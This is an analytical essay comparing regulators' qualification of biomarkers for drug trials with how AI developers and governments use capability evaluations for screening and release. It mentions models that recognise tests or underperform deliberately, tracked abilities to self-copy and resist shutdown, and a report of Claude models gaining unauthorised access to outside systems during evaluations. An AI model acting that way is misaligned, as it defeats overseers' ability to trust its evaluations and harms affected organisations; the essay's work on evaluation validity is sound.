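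In July 2025, five months before the qualification, the FDA had already allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density as the endpoint of its main trial. The IFP article argues that private agreements of this kind defeat the purpose of a public programme. But a mistake in such an agreement affects only one drug, so there is a case for accepting somewhat less evidence.

### An AI system that reads liver biopsies

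MASH is a serious liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring. In trials, researchers judge new drugs partly by biopsies, which pathologists score for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. They often disagree on the scores, and many trials use two pathologists, with a third to settle disputes. AIM-NASH, the PathAI system that took five years to qualify, scores digital images of the biopsies.

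The FDA (2025) announced on 8 December that it had qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool to go through any of its programmes for drug development tools. A pathologist must look at the whole image and the tool's scores, accept or reject each score, and take full responsibility for the result. The FDA based its decision on studies in which pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did without it.

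EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports that, in the final study, scores produced with the tool were no worse than individual pathologists' scores for fat and scarring, within a margin set in advance, and better for inflammation and swollen cells, on which pathologists disagree most. The validation covered more than 1,400 biopsies and 13,000 readings from four trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review of AI in medicine.

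Because a pathologist remained responsible, the final study tested the pathologist and the AI system together, and they had to match an ordinary pathologist. A system working alone would presumably have had to match the whole panel, or come close. PathAI still had to test the system by itself, and the European review also covers a study of the algorithm without supervision. This makes sense because a busy pathologist may accept a plausible score without much thought. In an earlier evaluation, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, 82% of the system's scores matched the experts' consensus without a pathologist's help, compared with 81% for the average pathologist.

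PathAI also had less to prove because it wasn't proposing a new surrogate. Regulators already accepted biopsy scores as endpoints in MASH trials, so PathAI had to show that AIM-NASH scores biopsies properly, but not that better scores mean longer or healthier lives.

The EMA committee gave the tool more influence than the FDA did, agreeing to its use by a single pathologist. In the United States, companies may not use it to replace either of the two pathologists or the tie-breaker, according to the trade news report *FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*. PathAI nevertheless promotes the tool in its own announcement as allowing "a single pathologist" to assess biopsies (PathAI, 2025). Under the stricter US terms, a mistake is less likely to go unnoticed, but a company saves little of the experts' time, even though saving that time was one reason for wanting the tool. Both decisions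 cover a use that can determine a trial's outcome. The European decision applies only to the current, "locked" version of the software, and PathAI may have to seek qualification again after a major change.

The WAYFIND trial tested a combination of three drugs in people whose MASH had already caused cirrhosis. The combination failed to meet the trial's main goal when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand, but met it when PathAI's tool was part of the scoring. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* presents the combination as a treatment that manual scoring overlooked. That may be right, since noisy scores can hide a real effect. But the comparison came after the trial, from the company that sells the tool, and only a study of how the patients fared later could show which scoring was correct.

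### Irregular heartbeats and the CAST trial

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die if they have frequent extra heartbeats. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, reasonably assuming that this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. Its investigators first gave the drugs to every candidate, then randomised only the patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

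The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though the biomarker had improved in every patient who entered the trial. Extra beats were still linked to death, and that link would have been good evidence for choosing high-risk patients for a trial, as companies do with kidney volume. It was inadequate evidence for approving a drug, because the extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and because the drugs had other effects on the heart.

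CAST is therefore a strong argument for requiring more evidence for a surrogate. It also suggests that more of the same data isn't enough. Observational studies of another 100,000 heart patients would have made the link between abnormal heartbeats and death more certain without showing what the drugs did. Only trials that measured both the heartbeats and the deaths could show that. The developers of the bone density surrogate assembled this kind of evidence.

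### Approval on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to work

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway looks like a clear exception to the principle that higher stakes require stronger evidence. The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which the company must then confirm in a further trial. A drug that doesn't work can therefore reach patients on weaker evidence than the FDA required for bone density, although the possible harm is at least as great.

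This case is less of an exception under the FDA's sliding rule, which takes into account the expected benefit as well as the risk. Osteoporosis already has several effective treatments, so women lose relatively little while researchers check a surrogate. Patients with liver cirrhosis from MASH have had far fewer options, so they lose more by waiting. The confirmatory trial can also catch a mistake later, whereas a drug with regular approval may never be tested again in this way.

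That second argument is only as good as the confirmatory trial. Patients may not want to join a trial that might give them a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug, and the company has less reason to hurry once the drug is on sale. If the trial takes eight years, doctors will have been prescribing the drug on the basis of the surrogate for eight years. A regulator who accepts weak evidence in return for a later check should treat the use as high-risk until the check is well under way.

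### Use outside the qualified context

Matching the evidence to a use helps only if people then use the biomarker that way. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* found the qualified combination of low amyloid and high tau in only six of the 28 Alzheimer's trials mentioned earlier, although 26 of the 28 began after the European decision. Thirteen mentioned a ratio between the two, which the regulators had discussed but not qualified. None of the eight trials that used kidney volume, four of which began after the European decision, combined it with age or kidney function, although the qualification requires this.

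These figures come from the entry criteria listed in a public registry, so they may miss details in the full protocols. Companies are also allowed to depart from a qualified use, and can always make their own case to a regulator. The harm in these examples was probably small, because a badly chosen group of participants mostly weakens a trial. Departing from the qualified use of the kidney panel would be much more dangerous if investigators relied on it for individual volunteers, or stopped running the standard tests that had justified accepting thin evidence for it.

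### Whether the evidence rose with the stakes

| Biomarker and use | What a wrong result could do | Main evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney volume, choosing participants | Weaken a trial | 925 patients, observational, plus a second dataset | Use with age and kidney function |
| Urinary proteins, rats | Mislead researchers until they examine the tissue | Up to 16 harmful and nine harmless compounds per marker | Voluntary, beside the microscope |
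| Urinary proteins, groups of volunteers | Lead to a harmful dose | 76 volunteers and 39 patients | Beside standard tests, healthy people only |
| AIM-NASH, scoring biopsies | Change a trial's result | More than 1,400 biopsies from four trials | Pathologist responsible, locked version (EMA) |
| Bone density, replacing fractures | Put a useless drug on the market | About 50 randomised trials | One measure, at 24 months, in one group of women |

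The evidence at the low and high ends of the table fits the principle well, but it doesn't rise steadily in between. The kidney panel could affect a volunteer's safety, yet its evidence came from 115 people, far fewer than the evidence for kidney volume. The FDA compensated by restricting the panel to a use in which other tests, low doses and the reversibility of injuries would limit the harm from a mistake. So the agency often fits the use to the evidence a developer already has, and evidence and stakes will then tend to match however much evidence that is.

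The pattern has other possible explanations. Bone density may have had 50 trials behind it mainly because companies had measured it in almost every osteoporosis trial for years. If only ten such trials had existed, the FDA might have refused, or it might have accepted ten as enough. We can't tell which from the successful cases. Refusals would be more informative, especially if the FDA had accepted one biomarker and turned down another with similar data but a different proposed use.

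The kidney proteins come closest to such a comparison. The FDA accepted limited data for a decision about a group, then asked for more when the developers wanted to make decisions about individuals, citing the new use as the reason. This is good evidence that the agency raises its demands with the stakes, at least within one project. It also fits what FDA staff intended. In a 2015 article cited by Lavezzari and Womack, they wrote that scrutiny should increase as a biomarker moves from exploration to decisions, but admitted that they had not defined the standards. The comparisons between different biomarkers are consistent with this intention, but they would look much the same if the FDA had accepted the best data available each time and restricted the biomarker's use to match.

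## Which decisions AI evaluations inform today, from screening to release

When the FDA had thin evidence for the kidney panel, it could limit the panel to a use the evidence supported. No regulator does this for AI evaluations. A developer can rely on a new test without anyone's approval, and can use the same test for several decisions.

Developers write most of the rules about which decisions AI evaluations inform. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies describe levels of capability that would pose a severe risk, and the companies compare their evaluation results with those levels.

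| Use of the result | What follows | Who decides | Does the result stand alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress | More research, or nothing yet | The developer's researchers | No decision depends on it |
| Choosing models for deeper testing | Specialists test the model, or testing ends | The developer's safety staff | Often, if the score is low |
| Switching on safeguards | Tighter security, limits on users or a pause | Safety staff advise and executives decide | A doubtful result can be enough |
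| Approving internal use | Employees start using the model | The developer | No, monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour also count |
| Approving public release | Customers start using the model | Executives, sometimes with oversight from the board | It can, if quick tests find no dangerous capability |
| Meeting a legal duty | The developer reports to a regulator, which may investigate | The developer first, then the regulator | No, it is part of a wider risk assessment |

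### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High and a Critical level for each of three dangerous capabilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High level for hacking if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish without help. It reaches the Critical level if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level.

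The company also tracks some capabilities that it can't yet measure rigorously or link to a specific harm, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The results of these evaluations mainly guide further research.

Every model that the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores, called "indicative thresholds", suggest that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. It checks the results of scalable evaluations with "deep dives", which are slower and more expensive and might involve experts trying to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluator.

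The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level, or ask for a deeper investigation. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can also conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and "recommend no further action". The company's executives make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

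An automated test can therefore be the main evidence for releasing a model, in which case it has to be as sensitive as the release decision requires. The group is supposed to consider all available evidence, including how sound the tests are. It may ask for a deep dive after a low score, but the framework doesn't require one. A false clearance can also affect other models, because OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one it has already found to be below the High level, unless it has reason to expect a large gain in capability.

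OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability. The framework gives no figure for either and sets the same aim whether a score will lead to more testing or to release.

OpenAI has more specific rules for running the tests. Staff should use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a harmful request. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, staff should also try retraining it, since criminals could do the same. This rule makes the test more demanding for riskier releases and more realistic, but it doesn't show that the score predicts what criminals would achieve.

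Even with these precautions, OpenAI treats the capability found in any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", so a low score can justify release only if the indicative threshold is well below the level that would be dangerous. The framework doesn't specify how large that margin should be.

### How the use of one model's results changed

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after preliminary evaluations of its unreleased model Astra, it could not rule out hacking capability at the Critical level. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only the High level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

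After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

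The first result was enough to switch on safeguards, though it didn't establish that Astra was dangerous. That was reasonable, because wrongly clearing Astra could have left a very capable hacking system poorly guarded, while a false alarm would have meant some weeks of delay and extra testing for OpenAI.

Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the hacking evaluations were no longer a reason to release it, and the case for release depended on its safeguards instead. A capability evaluation supports release only when it finds too little capability to worry about. For a more capable model, the important tests are of its safeguards, such as how easily users can get around its refusals. OpenAI's framework is stricter about these tests, because staff must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach.

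In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published.

### Internal use and further training

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, by breaking out of a test environment or damaging the developer's own systems. OpenAI now treats internal use as a separate decision from release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI contains models during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely when employees use them. A hacking score is less informative for internal use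 than for release, because an employee is much less likely than a criminal to ask the model to break into something. It matters more whether the model would do so on its own.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes "structured safety documentation" before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The company calls that an aspiration and was then still writing the framework for it.

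In November, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began working inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If an assessor shows that a monitoring system misses certain kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI learns of a weakness in its evidence that running the same system on more models couldn't reveal.

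### Anthropic's risk reports

Under its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's danger thresholds. It could also deploy a more capable model once it had put stronger safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

A test can be less accurate if it only has to show that a model is "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. If the model is far below the threshold, the test can underestimate it somewhat and still lead to the right decision, but a model just below the threshold needs a much better test. However, the developer has to estimate the distance with the same test, so a test that badly underestimates every model will make them all look far away.

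The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets rules for the contents, publication and external review of "Risk Reports". A risk report resembles the full evidence package for a biomarker, in that an evaluation is one part of a larger argument. An outside reviewer can then question both whether the model's score was low and whether the test would have detected the danger.

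Anthropic wants the governance of AI risk to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Proportional governance could mean stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, better tests for more serious decisions, or both. The FDA's sliding rule is explicitly about how strong the evidence must be.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind (2024) describes the clearest screening use in any of these policies. The company defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk, and runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is getting close to one. It promised to run them often enough to be warned before a model reaches that level. A model that "passes" one of these tests may be close to a dangerous level, whereas a model that passed in the hacking example was cleared.

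A test that gives an early warning leaves the developer a margin for error. Repeated testing gives the developer more chances to notice a dangerous model, unless every test shares a flaw, such as poor hacking tools, that hides the same capability.

When an evaluation result triggers an alarm, Google DeepMind applies a plan for reducing the risk. In 2024 it wrote that the plan should account for the balance of benefits and risks and for how the company intends to deploy the model. The FDA considers much the same factors when it decides how much evidence a biomarker needs, but Google DeepMind uses them to decide how to respond to a result.

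In September 2025, the company added a "holistic" assessment that builds on the early warnings. It includes a comprehensive analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company wrote that the framework is meant to address risks "in proportion to their severity". The most serious threats get the strictest governance and safeguards, but that does not commit the company to better validation of the tests behind the most serious decisions.

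Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell if the company's early-warning tests were too insensitive.

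### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

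Of the rules discussed here, the Code separates screening from full assessment most clearly. At chosen points in a model's life, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations. If those tests or other information suggest a greater risk, the developer has to investigate further. Evaluations in the full assessment must meet the standards of internal validity (they measure what they are supposed to measure), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the results).

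This requires better validation of the test itself as the stakes of its use rise. External validity is similar to the clinical validation of a biomarker, and reproducibility is part of analytical validation. But the Code doesn't set a minimum sensitivity or specify how many known dangerous models the test must be tried on, so two developers could both claim to meet the standard with very different amounts of evidence.

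The Code also regulates how hard developers must try to bring out a model's abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against a model that deceives its testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. That could mean giving the model better tools, more computing time or extra training. A developer worried about a skilled criminal group would have to test more thoroughly than one worried only about amateurs.

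The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows a developer to use a method less advanced than the state of the art if that method has "conclusively ruled out" the risk. This is reasonable for a model that nobody expects to be good at hacking, because a test can be less sensitive when the risk is already unlikely. For a model that might well be dangerous, a less advanced test would need much stronger validation before a developer relied on it to rule out the risk.

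Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find a qualified one or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, explains that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The benchmark then substitutes for an outside evaluation, much as bone density substitutes for fractures in a drug trial. Two models with the same score might still differ in some ability that the benchmark doesn't measure, so the developer needs evidence that the score is an adequate substitute. Apart from this exception, requiring outside evaluators mostly means more tests, although a good evaluator may notice that the developer's own tests are weak.

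The developer decides whether to release the model, but it must first send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards, as the law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office doesn't have to approve the report before release. It can act afterwards, when some of the harm from a false clearance may already have happened.

A legal duty can also change the question a test has to answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and that, unlike some legal duties, it doesn't depend on how much computing power was used in training. A score that answers OpenAI's internal question may therefore not answer the legal one, so in the FDA's terms these are two contexts of use.

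### Government vetting and outside auditors in the United States

American AI law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The federal government also tests models before release, if the developer agrees. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process, lasting up to a month, for vetting the most advanced models for national security risks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework for these reviews. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't judge whether the government's tests are better validated than the developers' own.

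On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

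The auditors have no deadline, and none of these commitments makes a release depend on what they find. If a company hires an auditor only to check that it ran all the tests it promised and reported the scores correctly, it could pass the audit with a test that misses half of all dangerous models. To discover this flaw, the auditor would have to examine how the company validated the test, and ideally try it on models already known to be dangerous.

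### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering stronger measures. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer described three main proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

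Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would regulate release most strictly, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also supports independent monitors inside the companies.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing the government to block a model matters most when an evaluation is inconclusive. If developers need approval, an inconclusive result can keep the model off the market until they produce better evidence, but it may not prevent release if the government can only block models it finds dangerous. An insensitive test can lead to the release of a dangerous model under either rule, and under the second, so can a missing or unfinished test.

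*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposal that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. How much protection this gave would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. Making a test compulsory doesn't make it more sensitive, and a short deadline could make it less sensitive by leaving evaluators no time to try better tools.

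### Two statements for one hacking test

None of these rules requires a developer to write a separate context-of-use statement for each evaluation. The invented statements below, starting with one for screening, show what such statements could look like for one test. The test gives a model copies of 40 programs with known flaws and counts how many it breaks into.

> Safety staff may use the test to decide which training versions of Model M, from version 4.01 onwards, specialists should examine first. The model gets a command line and a standard set of hacking tools, has no internet access, and may try each program ten times. Staff send a version to the specialists if it breaks into four or more programs. They also look at its scores on programming tests, and may send a version that breaks into fewer than four. Specialists will examine the version intended for release whatever its score. Nobody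 may use a low score as a reason to release a version or relax a safeguard.

A false clearance under this statement only delays the specialists' work on a dangerous version, because they are guaranteed to examine the final version. That guarantee keeps the stakes low, provided the specialists don't repeat the automated test with the same tools. Training versions can still do harm inside the company, so the statement also rules out using a low score to relax safeguards.

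For release, the developer would need a different statement.

> Executives may use the test, together with the other evidence listed here, to decide whether to release version 4.20 of Model M without special protections against hacking. Customers will use the model only through the developer's service. They can't retrain it, and the developer won't publish its weights. Testers use a copy of version 4.20 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and give it the best hacking tools available and as much computing time as a well-funded criminal group could afford. A score of three or fewer counts in favour of release only if outside specialists, using different tools and programs, have also failed to make the model break into well-protected systems, and staff have looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. If the specialists succeed, or the model scores four or more, the executives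 can't release it under this statement. The developer must repeat the tests if it changes the model, its tools or how customers can use it.

Both statements use the same tasks and cutoff. But the screening run uses standard tools and ten attempts, so a version that scores three there might score much higher with the tools and computing time allowed in the release run. The developer therefore can't reuse the screening score for the release decision.

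The release statement also limits how much the decision depends on the automated test, because the outside specialists have a real chance of catching the test's mistakes. If the developer dropped the specialists to meet a launch date, the automated test would become the main basis for release, and the statement would no longer apply to the decision.

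## Validating an AI evaluation for a release decision

A precise statement of use doesn't show that a test is good enough for that use. Executives who want to release version 4.20 of Model M, partly because it broke into three or fewer of the 40 programs, need some reason to believe that a dangerous version would have broken into more. The Biomarkers Consortium's grid of minimal and high evidence can help them list the evidence they need, but some of its rows have to change. An AI model might score low because it detects that it is being tested, which can't happen with a protein in the urine.

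### Kinds of validity from psychological testing

Nobody can measure intelligence or personality directly, so psychologists have spent more than a century working out when a test score justifies a conclusion about either. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies psychologists' methods to AI. In this tradition, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test's scores for a particular use, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. The FDA similarly qualifies a biomarker for one context of use.

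Salaudeen and colleagues ask how far a claim goes beyond what the test measured. A model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, can probably also solve textbook linear algebra problems, because the techniques overlap. The claim that it reasons as well as a human expert would need much more evidence, since reasoning includes common sense and other abilities that the Olympiad doesn't test.

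They describe five main forms of validity, each of which raises a question about the hacking test.

| Form of validity | Question about the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the 40 programs cover the kinds of system that criminals attack? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a test that researchers have already validated, or predict later attacks? |
| Construct | Do the scores reflect hacking ability, or something else, such as skill at following instructions? |
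| External | Would the model do about as well against other programs and defences? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? |

A test with weak evidence on some of these points can still support a modest claim. For example, the hacking test might show which training version hacks best. That would be enough to decide what specialists should examine first, but not to conclude that any version is harmless.

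Salaudeen and colleagues base the amount of evidence required on the size of the inference, whereas the FDA bases it on the benefits and harms of the use. A release decision requires strong evidence by both standards. The inference from "version 4.20 broke into three programs" to "customers can safely have version 4.20 without special protections" is large, and people outside the company would suffer much of the harm if it were wrong.

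### What minimal and high evidence would look like

The grid below adapts the consortium's levels to AI evaluations. The entries are illustrative and have no official standing.

| Kind of evidence | Minimal | High |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | A second run gives a similar score | The developer has measured how much scores vary across runs, prompts, tools and graders, and the variation is too small to change the decision |
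| Measuring the named ability | Specialists consider the tasks relevant | Scores track other tests of the same ability more closely than tests of different abilities |
| Predicting real outcomes | There is a plausible reason to expect a link | Studies in realistic conditions show that the test flags nearly all dangerous models |
| Full ability | Testers use standard tools | Specialists can't raise the score much with better tools, more time or extra training |
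| Test recognition | Staff read some transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test | The model behaves the same way when it takes the situation for real |
| Outside confirmation | An outsider reads the developer's report | Outsiders repeat the test, run their own and can publish the evidence |
| After the model changes | Staff repeat the test on each major version | The developer has decided in advance which changes require a new test and which require new validation |

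### Repeatability across runs and graders

A model's attempts vary from one run to the next, so part of any score is luck. Suppose a version has a 15% chance of breaking into each of the 40 programs, which makes six break-ins on average. The score from a single run would be below four about 13% of the time, but the average of five runs would be below four less than 2% of the time. More runs can't correct an error that affects all of them, such as a poor set of hacking tools.

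Few benchmark designers report this kind of variation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from articles at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers published benchmarks, so the private tests that AI companies use for release decisions may be better or worse.

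A computer can usually check whether a model has broken into a program, for instance by testing whether it retrieved a secret code hidden inside, but automatic scoring can still go wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seven had flawed tasks, and agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. A hacking test could instead give no credit to a model that broke in by a route the test's designers hadn't expected, and the model could then be wrongly cleared for release.

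Other evaluations need a person or another AI model to grade the results, for example to decide whether a model misled its user. Caban surveyed 55 published papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the share across the field may differ.

Correcting for chance matters because dangerous behaviour is usually uncommon. If 95 of 100 transcripts are harmless, a grader who calls all of them harmless is right 95% of the time and misses every dangerous one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a similar result from a pilot. An AI grader agreed with the author's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of judgement, but matched none of the labels on the outputs the author considered risky. The pilot had only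 18 test items and one person's labels, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Reynolds also limits the benchmark's use to diagnosing problems with test items, graders and particular models. The evidence doesn't support using it alone to certify a model for deployment. This restriction is close to a context-of-use statement, which few AI evaluations have.

Caban proposes that graders meet a higher standard of agreement as the stakes rise, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or risk, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a developer can deploy a model. The 0.67 threshold comes from an older convention, and the other two are Caban's. All three apply equally to graders who miss dangerous behaviour and graders who raise false alarms.

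Whether AI graders could meet such a standard seems to depend on what they grade. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an AI grader reached an alpha of 0.583 against the average rating of human crowdworkers, which is below Caban's lowest threshold but above the 0.320 that individual crowdworkers reached against the average of the others. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), AI scores agreed with those of trained human raters less than chance would predict, and the AI gave higher marks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) also found that AI graders gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official committee did.

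A grader that gives too much credit raises false alarms in a test for hacking and produces false clearances in a test for good behaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader validated on one kind of test is safe to use on another.

### Whether the test measures hacking ability

Hacking ability is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks using the example of mathematical reasoning. If several benchmarks measure it, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

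Scores on the hacking test should correlate more strongly with scores on other hacking tests than with scores on general programming tests. If the two correlations are equally strong, the test may mostly measure programming. A version with ordinary programming skill but unusually strong hacking skill could then get a low score.

In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Most defined the quality they were measuring, but researchers define nearly half of those qualities, such as harmlessness, in different ways. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format that could itself be difficult for a model. A model that found a flaw in a program but reported it in the wrong format might get no credit. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries, which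 would avoid some false clearances with little effort.

The 40 programs have known flaws, and if descriptions of those flaws are on the internet, the model may also have read them in training. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) notes that performance falls quickly when researchers keep a benchmark's questions and answers out of the training data. Having seen the answers makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a relatively safe error for a release decision. It is a bigger problem for screening if it makes all the training versions score alike.

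The set of tests can also have gaps. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Companies have private tests for some of these, but outsiders can't easily check them.

### Whether scores predict real outcomes

A model's own score can be a poor predictor of how well people perform with it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, summarises several randomised trials with doctors. In one by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 did well at diagnosis alone, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.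 Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of these later trials.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that biology novices' odds of answering correctly were about four times as high with AI as with ordinary internet access (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. On a benchmark of long virology questions, though, the two groups did about equally well. Novices with AI often scored close to the AI models working alone, and sometimes higher.

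A developer therefore can't assume that a model's score when it works alone is a cautious estimate of what users could do with it. The score overstated how much the model would help doctors in the first trial, but understated what some of the novices could do with it. The biology study also didn't measure real harm, because its tasks were all on a computer, and someone who answers virology questions correctly may still fail in a laboratory.

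Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites an analysis in which METR ranked its software tasks by how messy they were. No model completed more than 30% of the messier half, which METR considered closer to real work. Those models are long out of date, so a developer would have to check whether current ones still do worse on messy tasks.

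Some of the best evidence about AI models' hacking ability comes from evaluations that a configuration error had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such evaluations, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. These cases show that skills demonstrated in a test can work on real targets, but measuring how reliably they work would also require a count of failed attempts.

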